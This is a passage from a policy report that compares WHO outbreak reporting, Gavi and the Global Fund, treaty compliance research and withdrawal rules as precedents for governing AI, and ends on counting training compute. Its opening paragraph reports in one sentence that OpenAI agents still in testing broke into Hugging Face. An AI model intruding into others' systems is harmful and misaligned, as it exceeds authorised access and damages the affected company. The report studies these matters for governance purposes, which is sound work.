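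Such an ending could work as a mark of approval, as .bank does for banks, whose identity the registry checks. But it would do little to restrict developers, because an API works equally well under any other ending. ICANN could not easily prevent this, since its bylaws generally forbid it to regulate services that use domain names. Bayer acknowledges that developers could use unregistered APIs or run models privately. Licensing would also come too late for some dangers. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested, and no customer had access to them through an API.

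## Global health: outbreak reporting at the WHO and shared funds for medicines

Companies mostly follow internet standards because doing so is good for business. Reporting a disease outbreak, however, can badly hurt a country's economy, since other countries may shut out its travellers and goods. The World Health Organization (WHO), a UN agency, still relies on governments to report outbreaks early. Separate funds, such as Gavi and the Global Fund, help poorer countries pay for vaccines and medicines.

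### What a government must report

Almost every state has accepted the International Health Regulations, binding rules that WHO members rewrote in 2005 after the SARS epidemic. The Regulations cover chemical leaks and radiation as well as diseases. Each government designates an office, called its focal point, that WHO can contact at any time.

Four diseases require a report in all circumstances, according to WHO's *Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations (2005)*. They are smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, SARS, and human influenza of a new subtype. For other events, officials answer four questions:

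- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify WHO. A cluster of severe pneumonia cases with no known cause would normally qualify.

A government has 24 hours to notify WHO of an event, counted from its own assessment of the event rather than from the first patient, under the amended text attached to WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024). Several governments, including those of the United States, India and Russia, proposed also requiring states to finish the assessment within 48 hours (compiled in WHO, 2023). Members did not add that limit to the article on notification. An annex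 does expect countries to be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours, but outsiders can rarely prove when officials knew enough to decide.

WHO can also use other sources, such as news reports. It then asks the government concerned to confirm what they say, and the government has 24 hours to send whatever information it has. Countries should tell WHO within 24 hours, as far as practicable, when they find an infected traveller from abroad, so other countries may expose a government that hides an outbreak.

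### Who declares an emergency

WHO's director-general decides whether an event is a "public health emergency of international concern", after consulting the affected government and a committee of outside experts. The government can present its case to the committee, but it can't veto the decision or postpone the meeting. Amendments adopted in 2024 added a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency".

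After declaring an emergency, the director-general recommends measures such as screening travellers. Countries do not have to follow these recommendations, and the Regulations contain no penalties for breaking even the binding rules. WHO cannot legally compel countries to act, as the Ugandan newspaper New Vision explains. If a government refuses WHO's help and the danger is great enough, WHO should share what it knows with other governments. A country that blocks travellers or goods for more than 24 hours must normally give WHO its reasons, and WHO can ask it to reconsider.

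Changes to the Regulations bind every party that does not reject them in time, which for the 2024 amendments usually meant within ten months. South Centre (2025), a research organisation of developing countries, contrasts this with treaties that each government must ratify. Eleven of the 196 parties rejected the 2024 amendments, most because their parliaments had to approve the changes first. The United States rejected them on grounds of sovereignty. Canada has since accepted them, according to Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026).

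### The first weeks of COVID-19

The table compares the start of the pandemic with the duties in the Regulations.

| Date | What happened | Duty or power |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | Wuhan's health authority published a notice about unexplained pneumonia. WHO learned of the outbreak from the notice and a disease-alert service. | Governments notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event |
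| 1–3 January 2020 | WHO asked China for information on 1 January and received it on 3 January. | Governments reply within 24 hours |
| 2–11 January | Chinese laboratories had decoded the virus's genes by 2 January. A Shanghai team published them on 11 January without official approval. | Governments keep sending detailed information, including laboratory results |
| 20 January | Chinese officials confirmed that the virus spread between people. | As above |
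| 22–23 January | WHO's expert committee was divided, and the director-general did not declare an emergency. | The director-general decides after hearing the committee |
| 30 January | The director-general declared an emergency. WHO knew of 98 cases in 18 countries outside China. | As above |

China maintains that it informed WHO promptly and openly. Its late reply of 3 January probably did less harm than its delays in sharing the virus's genome and the evidence of spread between people, which other countries needed to prepare tests and protect hospital staff. The Associated Press later obtained recordings in which WHO officials complained privately about the lack of data, while WHO praised China in public. Because WHO cannot demand entry to a country, it has a strong reason to avoid offending governments.

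An independent panel led by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, former leaders of New Zealand and Liberia, concluded in May 2021 that WHO could have declared an emergency by 22 January 2020. It also called February a lost month, because many governments waited to see what would happen even after WHO declared one. Faster reporting would have given governments more time to act, but some might not have used it.

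The panel wanted WHO to be able to publish information about outbreaks without a government's approval and to send investigators at short notice. The 2024 amendments granted neither power. WHO must still consult the affected government before it passes on what that government has reported, and it can only offer to send a team.

### South Africa and Omicron

South Africa reported a new variant of the COVID-19 virus, later named Omicron, to WHO on 24 November 2021. Britain announced a ban on flights from southern Africa the next day, and dozens of other governments soon imposed restrictions. South Africa's foreign ministry compared the bans to punishing the country for its skill in genetic sequencing. Dutch scientists then found Omicron in samples taken as early as 19 November, so the bans came too late to keep it out of Europe.

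Earlier that year, a committee reviewing the Regulations had warned that fear of travel and trade restrictions discouraged governments from reporting. A ban can still make sense for the country imposing it, because even a short delay in a variant's arrival may give hospitals time to prepare. But if many countries impose bans, the next government to find a dangerous variant has a reason to wait before reporting it.

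### How donors limit WHO

Before members agreed on reforms in 2022, assessed contributions covered less than a fifth of WHO's budget. Most of the rest was voluntary money that donors had earmarked for purposes such as eradicating polio. WHO could not simply move polio money to an outbreak of another disease, and programmes that donors found less interesting were underfunded. Members agreed to raise assessed contributions in stages, to half of the core budget by 2030–31.

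The United States was WHO's largest donor, giving about 1.3 billion dollars in 2022 and 2023. President Trump ordered the country's withdrawal in January 2025, and it took effect on 22 January 2026, with about 260 million dollars of US contributions unpaid. WHO cut its planned budget for 2026–27 by about a fifth, to 4.2 billion dollars, and expected to lose nearly a quarter of its staff by mid-2026. Other donors were also reducing aid, which contributed to the cuts. Higher assessed contributions would have made the budget steadier but could not have stopped a member from leaving.

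### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

WHO members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, with the United States absent from the final talks. They postponed the hardest part, an annex on sharing pathogens and the products that companies develop from them. Countries cannot sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is ready, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026). Sixty countries must then ratify it for it to take effect.

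Under the agreement, participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO rapid access to 20 per cent of their production of relevant vaccines, medicines and tests during a pandemic emergency. They would donate at least half of that and sell the rest at affordable prices. In return, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens.

Poorer countries want firm guarantees because they have shared samples before and received little in return. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to WHO's laboratories after learning that a foreign company had used one to develop a vaccine that Indonesians might not be able to afford. WHO members responded in 2011 with a separate scheme for influenza, under which companies sign contracts promising vaccines or other help in a future pandemic.

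African governments now propose a "federated model", in which samples and data stay with the country or region that supplied them. Before using them, a manufacturer would have to accept an access agreement and sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). The European Union's rival model also includes binding contracts. According to *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026), the two models differ on where samples and data should stay and when companies should begin to owe benefits. Governments also disagree about whether the annex should contain complete standard contracts or only minimum terms, leaving WHO to negotiate the details with each company.

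Richer countries want companies to be able to obtain genetic sequences anonymously, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. Nobody would then know which companies owed benefits. But open access is faster. Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine two days after the Shanghai team published the virus's genes. Contracts signed before a pandemic would remove much of this conflict, because companies could start work at once and WHO would already have their promises.

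In September 2026, negotiators were still discussing which pathogens the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) should cover and which laboratories and databases would take part, according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026). A ninth round of talks ended on 13 November without a final text. *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (Boursorama, 2026) reports that three more will follow between January and March. Governments have promised to finish by May 2027, a year after the original deadline, according to *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (WHO, 2026).

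### Gavi: vaccine makers on the board

Gavi, a public-private partnership founded in 2000, helps lower-income countries buy vaccines. It pools their demand, so manufacturers can plan for large, steady orders and offer lower prices. The price of a vaccine against five childhood diseases fell from more than 3 dollars a dose in the mid-2000s to less than 1 dollar in 2017. Countries pay part of the cost, and their share rises with their income until they pay all of it.

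Gavi's board has long had 28 seats. Donor governments and developing countries have five each. WHO, the UN children's fund UNICEF, the World Bank and the Gates Foundation have one each, as do research institutes and civil society. Vaccine makers have two, one for companies in industrialised countries and one for those in developing countries. Nine independent members and the chief executive, who has no vote, fill the rest. The board seeks consensus first and, if it can't reach it, can decide by a two-thirds majority.

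The manufacturers know how quickly they can expand production, but they also sell to Gavi, so Gavi's rules require board members to stay out of decisions in which they have a conflict of interest. The manufacturers also have only two of the 27 votes, too few to force a decision through.

### The Global Fund: two blocs that must both agree

The Global Fund, founded in 2002, pays for work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. Its board has 20 voting members in two blocs of ten. The donor bloc has eight seats for governments and one each for companies and private foundations. The other bloc has seven seats for developing countries and three for civil society, including one for people living with the diseases.

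If the Global Fund's board can't reach consensus, a decision needs two thirds of each bloc, which means seven votes out of ten on each side when everyone is present. A proposal supported by all ten donors but only six members of the other bloc would fail, even with 16 of the 20 votes. The ozone fund also requires support from both sides, but only a simple majority of each. Neither side can impose its plans at the Global Fund, though donors still decide how much to give.

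The Global Fund can also stop paying a country that misuses its money, while WHO has no comparable power over governments that report late. In 2005 the Fund suspended its grants to Uganda after auditors found serious mismanagement, and restored them about three months later when the government agreed to reforms. But suspending health grants can hurt patients who had nothing to do with the misconduct, so a suspension is hard to keep in place for long.

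Gavi estimates that the vaccines it has supported since 2000 have prevented more than 18 million deaths. The Global Fund estimates that the programmes it supports have saved 70 million lives. Both estimates depend on models of what would have happened without the programmes, and the Global Fund's figure includes work that governments and other donors also paid for. Even if the estimates are much too high, both funds have probably saved millions of lives.

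### Falling short of the target

Recent fundraising has gone badly, and COVAX, the programme for sharing COVID-19 vaccines, was also late.

| Programme | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gavi, for 2026–30 | 11.9 billion dollars | More than 9 billion pledged at its June 2025 summit |
| Global Fund, latest three-year round | 18 billion dollars | 11.34 billion pledged at its November 2025 summit |
| COVAX | 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 | Fewer than 1 billion by then, and nearly 2 billion by the end of 2023 |

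The United States announced that it would stop funding Gavi, which it accused of neglecting vaccine safety, but pledged 4.6 billion dollars to the Global Fund. Some other donors had not announced their pledges when the Global Fund's summit ended. Pledged money can also arrive late or not at all. In 2025 the Global Fund had to cut 1.43 billion dollars from grants it had already awarded.

Gavi, WHO and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, set up COVAX in 2020 to buy vaccines for all participating countries, with donors paying for 92 poorer ones. But rich countries had already reserved most of the early supply through their own contracts, and COVAX did not have enough money to compete. COVAX also relied heavily on one manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India, and lost this main source when infections surged in India in early 2021 and the government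 held back vaccine exports. By the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

### Why anyone would report an AI incident

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* counts more than 7,900 AI incidents in 2024, up from about 400 in 2019. The data come from a monitor that the OECD compiles from news reports, so part of the increase may reflect greater press interest, and incidents that companies keep to themselves do not appear.

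AI companies face much the same choice as governments with an outbreak. Leaving aside conscience and any help on offer, reporting pays when:

Cost of reporting < chance of discovery × cost of being caught hiding it

Suppose a company learns that its model helped someone break into a hospital's computers. Reporting this would cost it 10 million dollars in lost customers. If it stayed silent and someone found out, it would lose 30 million. Reporting would therefore save it money only if the chance of discovery was above a third. The table shows how two changes in the rules would affect this threshold.

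| Rules | Cost of reporting | Cost of being caught | Reporting pays if the chance of discovery is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special rules | 10 million | 30 million | 33% |
| Confidential reports, which lose fewer customers | 5 million | 30 million | 17% |
| A fine of 20 million for concealment | 10 million | 50 million | 20% |
| Both | 5 million | 50 million | 10% |

Aviation already combines protection for people who report mistakes with penalties. American pilots can report mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator waives penalties for many accidental violations reported within ten days. The waiver does not cover deliberate violations or crimes.

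An AI agency could also discover more incidents by accepting reports from victims, employees, cloud companies and independent researchers, much as WHO uses news reports, but it would need a way to check them. Doctors in another country can test an infected traveller, whereas the records that explain an AI system's behaviour often belong to the company that runs it, so a right to inspect those records would matter more than a 24-hour reporting deadline.

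Keeping a report confidential can leave other people in danger. If a model has a flaw that criminals can exploit, other companies using it need to know quickly. The agency could warn them without naming the company that reported the flaw, at least until that company had fixed it. Hiding the company's identity would be harder if it were the only one selling the model.

Fines could discourage companies from concealing incidents, but governments are unlikely to accept fines for themselves. Governments may also want to conceal incidents to protect a leading national company or a military project, and the planned AI incident channel between the United States and China will not change that. They could agree in advance to offer technical help to a country that reports an incident, and not to restrict its AI products just because it reported one. The response to Omicron suggests that such a promise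 would be hard to keep in a crisis, when voters expect their leaders to act.

### A Gavi for AI

Ho and colleagues cite Gavi and the Global Fund as precedents for their Frontier AI Collaborative, which would give poorer countries access to advanced AI. They suggest this access could also encourage countries to join an agreement on AI safety. However, the United States and China would have little need for such access.

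A Gavi for AI could use its members' combined demand to negotiate lower prices and to persuade developers to support languages they would otherwise neglect. As Ho and colleagues point out, access alone would not be enough, because many intended users lack reliable internet, computing power or training. Gavi has a similar problem with vaccines, so it also pays for refrigerators and better health services. But Gavi can measure how many children have received a vaccine that works, while the benefit of giving a school or ministry an AI model is much harder to estimate, so donors to an AI fund might lose interest sooner.

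Unlike a vaccine dose, which protects one person, an AI model can serve millions of people if its developer has enough computing power. But when computing power is scarce, richer customers can outbid everyone else, as they did for COVID-19 vaccines. A fund would therefore need contracts and money in place before a shortage began. It might require developers to reserve a fixed share of their capacity, as the Pandemic Agreement would require of manufacturers.

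The fund should also buy from developers in several countries, because any government could keep supplies at home, as India did in 2021. Giving countries copies of the models would protect them from being cut off but would also make misuse harder to stop. For the most capable models, the fund would probably have to offer access through the developer's computers and accept some dependence on foreign suppliers.

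## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares the ten cases. Intelsat appears as it worked between 1973 and 2001, when it became a private company.

| Case | Members | Who pays | How it decides | How breaches come to light | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | 178 states | Assessed contributions for inspections, voluntary ones for aid | Board of 35, mostly by simple majority | Accounts, inspections, samples | Report to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions |
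| Chemical and biological weapons treaties | 193 and 189 states | Assessed contributions (OPCW) | OPCW: consensus, then two thirds. Biological treaty: consensus | OPCW: declarations and inspections. Biological treaty: no checks | OPCW: loss of voting rights. Biological treaty: complaint to the Security Council |
| ICAO | 193 states | Mostly assessed contributions | Council adopts standards by two thirds; a majority of members can reject them | Audits of governments | Other governments restrict the country's airlines |
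| FATF and Basel Committee | 40 and 45 members | Members (FATF) | Consensus | Peer review | FATF: banks avoid listed countries. Basel: a poor grade |
| Montreal Protocol | 198 parties | Richer members, on the UN scale | Consensus, then two thirds with a majority of both developing and developed countries | Governments' reports, measurements of the air | Aid with conditions, possible loss of trading rights |
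| IPCC | 195 states | Voluntary contributions, unpaid authors | Consensus | No commitments to break | – |
| CERN | 25 states | Assessed contributions | One vote each; two thirds for new programmes | Unpaid contributions | Loss of vote, expulsion |
| Intelsat | About 100 states in 1980 | Investors, according to use | Board votes according to investment | Missed payments, consultations about rival satellites | Loss of rights; only advice about rivals |
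| ICANN and IETF | Companies, engineers, users; governments advise | Fees from domain companies (ICANN) | ICANN: board vote. IETF: rough consensus | Complaints, contract checks | ICANN: loss of contract. IETF: products that do not work with others |
| WHO and health funds | 196 parties to the health regulations; donors and recipients in the funds | WHO: assessed and voluntary contributions. Funds: donations | WHO: director-general declares emergencies. Global Fund: two thirds of both blocs | Governments' reports, news, audits of grants | WHO: no penalty. Global Fund: suspended grants |

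### Starting small

Six of the ten cases now include almost every state, but some began much smaller. Only 46 countries ratified the Montreal Protocol at first, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*. They included all the major producers of ozone-depleting chemicals, so the treaty could work from the start. Its trade limits and fund then gave other countries reasons to join.

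Clubs can expand by admitting new members or by getting outsiders to follow their rules. Intelsat admitted new members and gave them votes. FATF and the Basel Committee mostly spread their rules and kept the votes for a few members. Spreading rules was quicker because they did not have to renegotiate with each newcomer, but it works only if outsiders need something the members control, such as access to New York's banks. CERN has no such leverage, and its membership has only about doubled in seventy years.

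Near-universal bodies have to deal with members that join and then cheat. Expelling them makes sense for an organisation that provides a benefit, such as CERN, but much less for one that monitors something dangerous, such as the OPCW.

### Who gains influence by paying

Assessed contributions stop members from choosing which programmes to fund, but a large contributor can still threaten to leave. Germany's assessed share of CERN's contributions is about a fifth. If Germany left, the other members would have to pay about 26 per cent more to keep the budget the same.

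A donor that makes voluntary contributions can influence an organisation without threats, by paying for the work it prefers, as WHO's donors do, and leaving the rest short of money.

User fees make an organisation less dependent on governments and more dependent on its customers. ICANN's income is fairly secure because nobody else runs a widely used master list of domain endings. Intelsat lost that security once its customers could switch to cables and rival satellites.

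Inspectorates such as the IAEA and the OPCW have a particular reason to use assessed contributions, because if funding were voluntary, a country could weaken the inspections it faces by cutting its donation.

### Who can block a decision

The voting rules differ greatly in how much opposition it takes to stop a proposal. The table assumes that every member attends and votes.

| Rule | Example | Smallest opposition that can block |
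|---|---|---|
| Consensus | FATF | One member |
| Qualified majority | OPCW Executive Council, 28 of 41 votes | 14 members |
| Qualified majority in each bloc | Global Fund, 7 of 10 votes on each side | 4 members of one bloc |
| Votes according to investment | Intelsat's board from 1973 | 4 governors with more than a third of the votes |

Consensus works well while members want roughly the same thing, but it becomes a problem when one of them falls out with the rest. Wasil and colleagues report that critics accuse Russia of blocking updates to the export control lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates controls on weapons and dual-use technology. Deciding by qualified majority prevents a single member from blocking decisions in this way.

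A double majority suits the Global Fund because donors and recipients need each other's cooperation, while votes weighted by investment suited a commercial service like Intelsat.

How quickly an organisation can make a change often depends less on the vote than on what governments must do afterwards. ICAO adopted its aircraft-tracking standard in under two years but took ten years to enlarge its Council, because governments had to ratify that change. A government that does nothing accepts a new ICAO standard or a change to the health regulations, but holds up a change that needs ratification. The Basel Committee has a related problem, since its members can agree on a rule by consensus and then take years to put it into law.

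### Finding a breach and punishing it

The political scientist Dai points out that researchers had long seen providing information about compliance as a basic function of international institutions, but had done little to specify how institutions provide it. The methods in the ten cases range from self-reporting to surprise inspections. WHO's methods are near the weak end. Governments assess their own readiness for outbreaks each year, and critics question these reports because governments can manipulate them, according to *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic*. Outside experts can also evaluate a country, but only if it volunteers.

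An organisation needs fewer inspectors when a breach immediately hurts someone who can complain. An exporter notices a new tariff, and a customer notices when a registrar loses a domain name. Nobody outside a secret laboratory notices a stock of anthrax until it leaks or someone uses it, so complaints are a particularly bad way to detect breaches of the biological weapons treaty.

Detection and punishment are usually separate jobs. Among the ten cases, ICANN and the Global Fund come closest to doing both, because they can withdraw a contract or a grant. Most of the others depend on outsiders:

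- The IAEA reports to the Security Council.
- ICAO's audits inform other aviation authorities.
- FATF's lists influence banks.

Outsiders punish most reliably when it also serves their interests. A bank that avoids a listed country reduces its risk of a fine, and an aviation authority that restricts unsafe airlines protects its own passengers. Punishing a country may require members of the Security Council to give up trade or abandon an ally, so they often do nothing.

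Many organisations can also suspend a member's voting rights, as the OPCW did with Syria. This matters little to a government that values its secret programme more than its vote. Several of the organisations have embarrassed a great power, but none has reliably punished one.

### What 224 studies of treaties found

A few famous cases cannot show which designs work in general. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) instead combined the results of many statistical studies in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. They searched 11 databases, screened 24,096 records and found 224 studies of treaties' effects, as Hoffman explains in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. About 82 of the studies gave enough detail for their results to be combined, and the analysis covered 53 treaties, according to Nautilus'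 *Do International Treaties Work?*.

*International law's effects on health and its social determinants* set out the plan for the study, including the planned comparisons between types of treaty. Publishing the plan in advance makes it harder to present a striking pattern found in the results as what the study set out to test.

Studies of child labour, trade and pollution use different units, so the researchers converted their results to a common measure called a Z-statistic:

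Z = estimated effect ÷ standard error

A Z-statistic shows how clearly an effect can be distinguished from chance, but it doesn't on its own show how large the effect is. It is the estimate divided by its standard error, which indicates how far the estimate is likely to be off by chance. If a study finds that a treaty cut pollution by 6 per cent, with a standard error of 2 percentage points, Z is 3, and chance alone would rarely produce a value that high. With four times as much data, the standard error would typically halve, so Z would rise to 6 even if the estimated cut were still 6 per cent.

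*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, summarises the results for policymakers. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved what their drafters intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average. The 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) was even associated with less child labour, while the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards and face few consequences when they break them.

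Outside trade and finance, treaties did better if they had an enforcement mechanism, meaning a court, committee or other legal authority could impose a specific consequence. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Nautilus reports that trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement.

Treaties negotiated by fewer countries also tended to have larger effects, perhaps because large groups weaken the text until everyone can accept it. This supports starting with a small group of countries, but countries that already agree are more likely to negotiate in small groups, which may explain some of the difference.

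According to Democracy Without Borders, studies found the largest effects when they measured from the date a treaty was signed, much smaller effects when they measured from ratification, and none when they measured from the date the treaty took legal force. The researchers take this as evidence that negotiating and signing a treaty changes how governments behave. But governments may also sign when they have already decided to change, in which case the earlier decision would explain the change in behaviour.

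These findings have several limits:

- The absence of a measurable average effect does not prove that the treaties failed. An average can hide some successes among many failures, and weak data can hide a real effect.
- Countries do not join treaties at random. Almost every country has ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child, so researchers have hardly any non-members to compare with its members.
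- Governments may accept enforcement mainly where they already expect to comply. Treaties with sanctions would then do better even if the sanctions had little effect.
- Oversight may be useful only when someone is ready to act on its findings. An average across all treaties with oversight could miss this.
- FATF, the Basel Committee, the IPCC and ICANN do not rest on treaties of their own, so the study says little about them.

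Poirier and Hoffman nevertheless conclude that future treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement mechanisms. The evidence does not support a conclusion this strong. The results are a good reason to ask, before signing a treaty, what will happen to violators, but they do not show that every treaty without sanctions is useless.

### Do most states comply because treaties ask little?

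Scholars have argued since the 1990s about whether enforcement is needed at all. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) assumes that states tend to keep their promises. Because states negotiated the treaty, it probably reflects their interests to some extent. Following an agreed rule also saves officials from weighing the advantages and disadvantages again each time.

Chayes and Chayes do not claim to have proved this assumption, because they think nobody can measure compliance in general. Iraq, for example, invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and there is no obvious way to weigh the violations against the compliance. In *On compliance*, they cite the political scientist Robert Keohane, who searched two hundred years of American foreign relations and found only forty interesting cases in which keeping a commitment had become seriously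 inconvenient.

On this view, most breaches are not deliberate. The treaty may be unclear, the government may lack the staff or money to comply, or social and economic conditions may have changed. The remedies are better procedures for settling disputes, technical and financial help, and more openness about what each country is doing. Sanctions are expensive, hard to organise and often ineffective.

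Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is usually high but doubt that this shows enforcement is unnecessary. They imagine a school board member who cuts the rehearsals of her district's orchestras and finds that they still make few mistakes. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras may have switched to easier music. Similarly, governments can achieve high compliance by making only commitments that are easy to keep.

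Downs and colleagues therefore want to know a treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A deep treaty usually offers more to gain from cheating, so it needs a stronger punishment. In a simple version of their argument, other members respond to a violation by suspending cooperation with the cheat for *k* years. Cheating does not pay if:

Gain from cheating ≤ yearly benefit of the treaty × (δ + δ² + … + δᵏ)

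Here δ is how much a government values a benefit next year compared with the same benefit now. Downs and colleagues use 0.95, which corresponds to an interest rate of about 5 per cent. Suppose a treaty is worth 10 million dollars a year to a country.

| Length of punishment | Largest gain from cheating that it can deter |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 9.5 million dollars |
| 2 years | 18.5 million |
| 10 years | 76 million |
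| Permanent | 190 million |

Even permanent punishment has a limited effect, because a country cares less about losses in the distant future. In Downs and colleagues' model, two countries with tariffs of 100 per cent can sustain a 5 per cent cut with a punishment of two periods. With permanent punishment, they can sustain a cut of at most about 37 per cent.

Trade rules followed this pattern. Under GATT, a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling against it, and members authorised retaliation only once in almost half a century. When governments agreed on much deeper commitments in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization, where retaliation goes ahead unless every member agrees to stop it. Even this system depended on governments' continued support. The United States later blocked the appointment of appeal judges, and from December 2019 too few were left to hear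 appeals.

Other treaties also required less than they appeared to. SALT II, a 1979 nuclear arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, reduced the number of missile launchers and bombers but let the number of weapons rise by 50 to 70 per cent. Downs and colleagues also call the Montreal Protocol shallow, citing economists who found that it mostly confirmed cuts polluters were already prepared to make.

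That judgment fits the original treaty better than it fits the later full phase-out and fund. Governments can evidently deepen an agreement by rewarding compliance as well as by punishing violations, although the Montreal Protocol also kept its trade limits.

The ozone problem was easier than some others, which helped. *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements lessons from 20 years of INEA* explains that researchers call a problem "benign" when states want the same outcome and more "malign" the further apart their preferences are. Some researchers consider ozone a benign problem for the European Community. Chloride pollution in rivers is malign because upstream and downstream countries want different things.

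The ten cases offer support for both sides of the dispute. Lack of capacity explains many of the poor results in ICAO's audits and Russia's failure to stop making CFCs on time, but not the Soviet biological weapons programme or Syria's false declarations. Whether a government hides its breach is one practical clue to whether capacity is the problem. Russia admitted in advance that it would miss its deadline, so other members could negotiate conditions for helping it. An offer of training is unlikely to persuade a government to end a weapons programme it is concealing.

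A treaty can also fail even when its members comply fully. Chayes and Chayes note that members of the international whaling treaty kept fully to their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

### How a country leaves

A government that no longer wants to follow a treaty's rules may be able to withdraw legally. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can withdraw as the treaty's own terms allow, or at any time if all the other parties agree. If the treaty has no withdrawal clause, a state can leave without that consent only if the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. Changed circumstances justify withdrawal only in rare cases, which Finke sets out.

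WHO's constitution has no withdrawal clause. When the Soviet Union announced in 1949 that it was leaving, WHO treated it as an inactive member until it returned in the 1950s. When the United States joined, it reserved the right to leave with one year's notice, and it used this right in 2025.

Many arms treaties let a country leave if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. The country decides for itself whether this has happened, so the clause mainly requires it to give its reasons and wait. The notice period is three months under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention, and was six months under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the United States left in 2002.

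Notice periods give other members time to respond, but a determined government can get around them. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, then suspended the withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. In 2003 it claimed that only one day of the notice period remained. Many members still do not recognise the withdrawal.

The Paris Agreement on climate barred withdrawal for its first three years and then required a year's notice. The United States left as soon as it could, rejoined, and left again. Its second withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026, according to *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World*. Other governments did not follow the United States out. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, by contrast, one country's notice ended the agreement for everyone, and Japan gave that notice in 1934.

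The four months' notice that Finke recommends for an AI agreement would be fairly short by past standards, at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements in an earlier study.

A country can also stop cooperating without leaving a treaty. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, having already halted inspections. Both governments promised to keep to the limits, as Wasil and colleagues recount, but neither could send inspectors to check. The treaty has since expired. No country has ever formally left the Biological Weapons Convention, and the Soviet Union remained a member while violating it.

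### When a great power leaves or loses its place

A country that loses its vote or council seat, as Russia has at FATF, ICAO and the OPCW, has less influence but must still meet its obligations. This makes sense for bodies that monitor risks, although a country with no say may become less willing to cooperate.

Withdrawal ends most of those obligations, and the damage to the organisation depends on what the country contributed. Other donors could in principle replace the American money that WHO and the IPCC lost, but they could not replace American approval of the IPCC's summaries. Neither organisation could have kept the United States in by threatening to punish it.

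Time to prepare can limit the harm when a country's participation ends. CERN had more than two and a half years to replace its Russian partners, while WHO had one year's notice of the American withdrawal.

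## How AI differs, and what AI organisations have copied so far

Copying an organisation's rules will achieve little if its methods depend on a property of uranium or aircraft that AI lacks. Critics of the comparisons say AI differs in that people can copy models freely, inspectors may not understand them, private companies build them, they improve quickly, and governments disagree about how dangerous they are.

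### Inspectors can count chips but not copies

Nuclear accounting works because nuclear material can't be copied. If someone removes 8 kg of plutonium from a store, the store holds 8 kg less, and good instruments can detect the difference. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original file unchanged. A model made up of a trillion one-byte numbers fits on a pocket-sized drive, and no audit can establish how many copies exist.

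Inspectors could instead count what a developer needs to make a model. Ansari gives three reasons why compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms. Large training runs need facilities that use a lot of power, governments can restrict sales of advanced chips, and computation can be expressed as a number. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training uses 40 per cent of that capacity:

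100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 million seconds ≈ 10²⁶ operations a month

That is the threshold Belfield described for extra scrutiny, so the data centre could reach it in about a month. Inspectors could compare the centre's capacity with the work its owner declared. The centre could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations in a year. If the inspectors' estimate were 5 per cent too low, they could miss about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. That amount is below Belfield's threshold but six times the 10²⁵ at which EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk.

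Any fixed threshold for training compute also goes out of date, because the compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. Developers can also stay under a threshold by training a small model on the answers of a large one. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' self-reported figures, with no independent technical way to check them.

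Bomb designs can be copied, as AI models can, but they are useless without uranium or plutonium, so nuclear inspectors concentrate on those materials. A copied model also needs chips to run, but far fewer than its developer used to train it, so it is closer to a finished weapon than to a blueprint. Counting chips could help governments control who trains the next frontier model, but it would do much less to contain a model whose weights had already leaked.

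### Meters inside the chips

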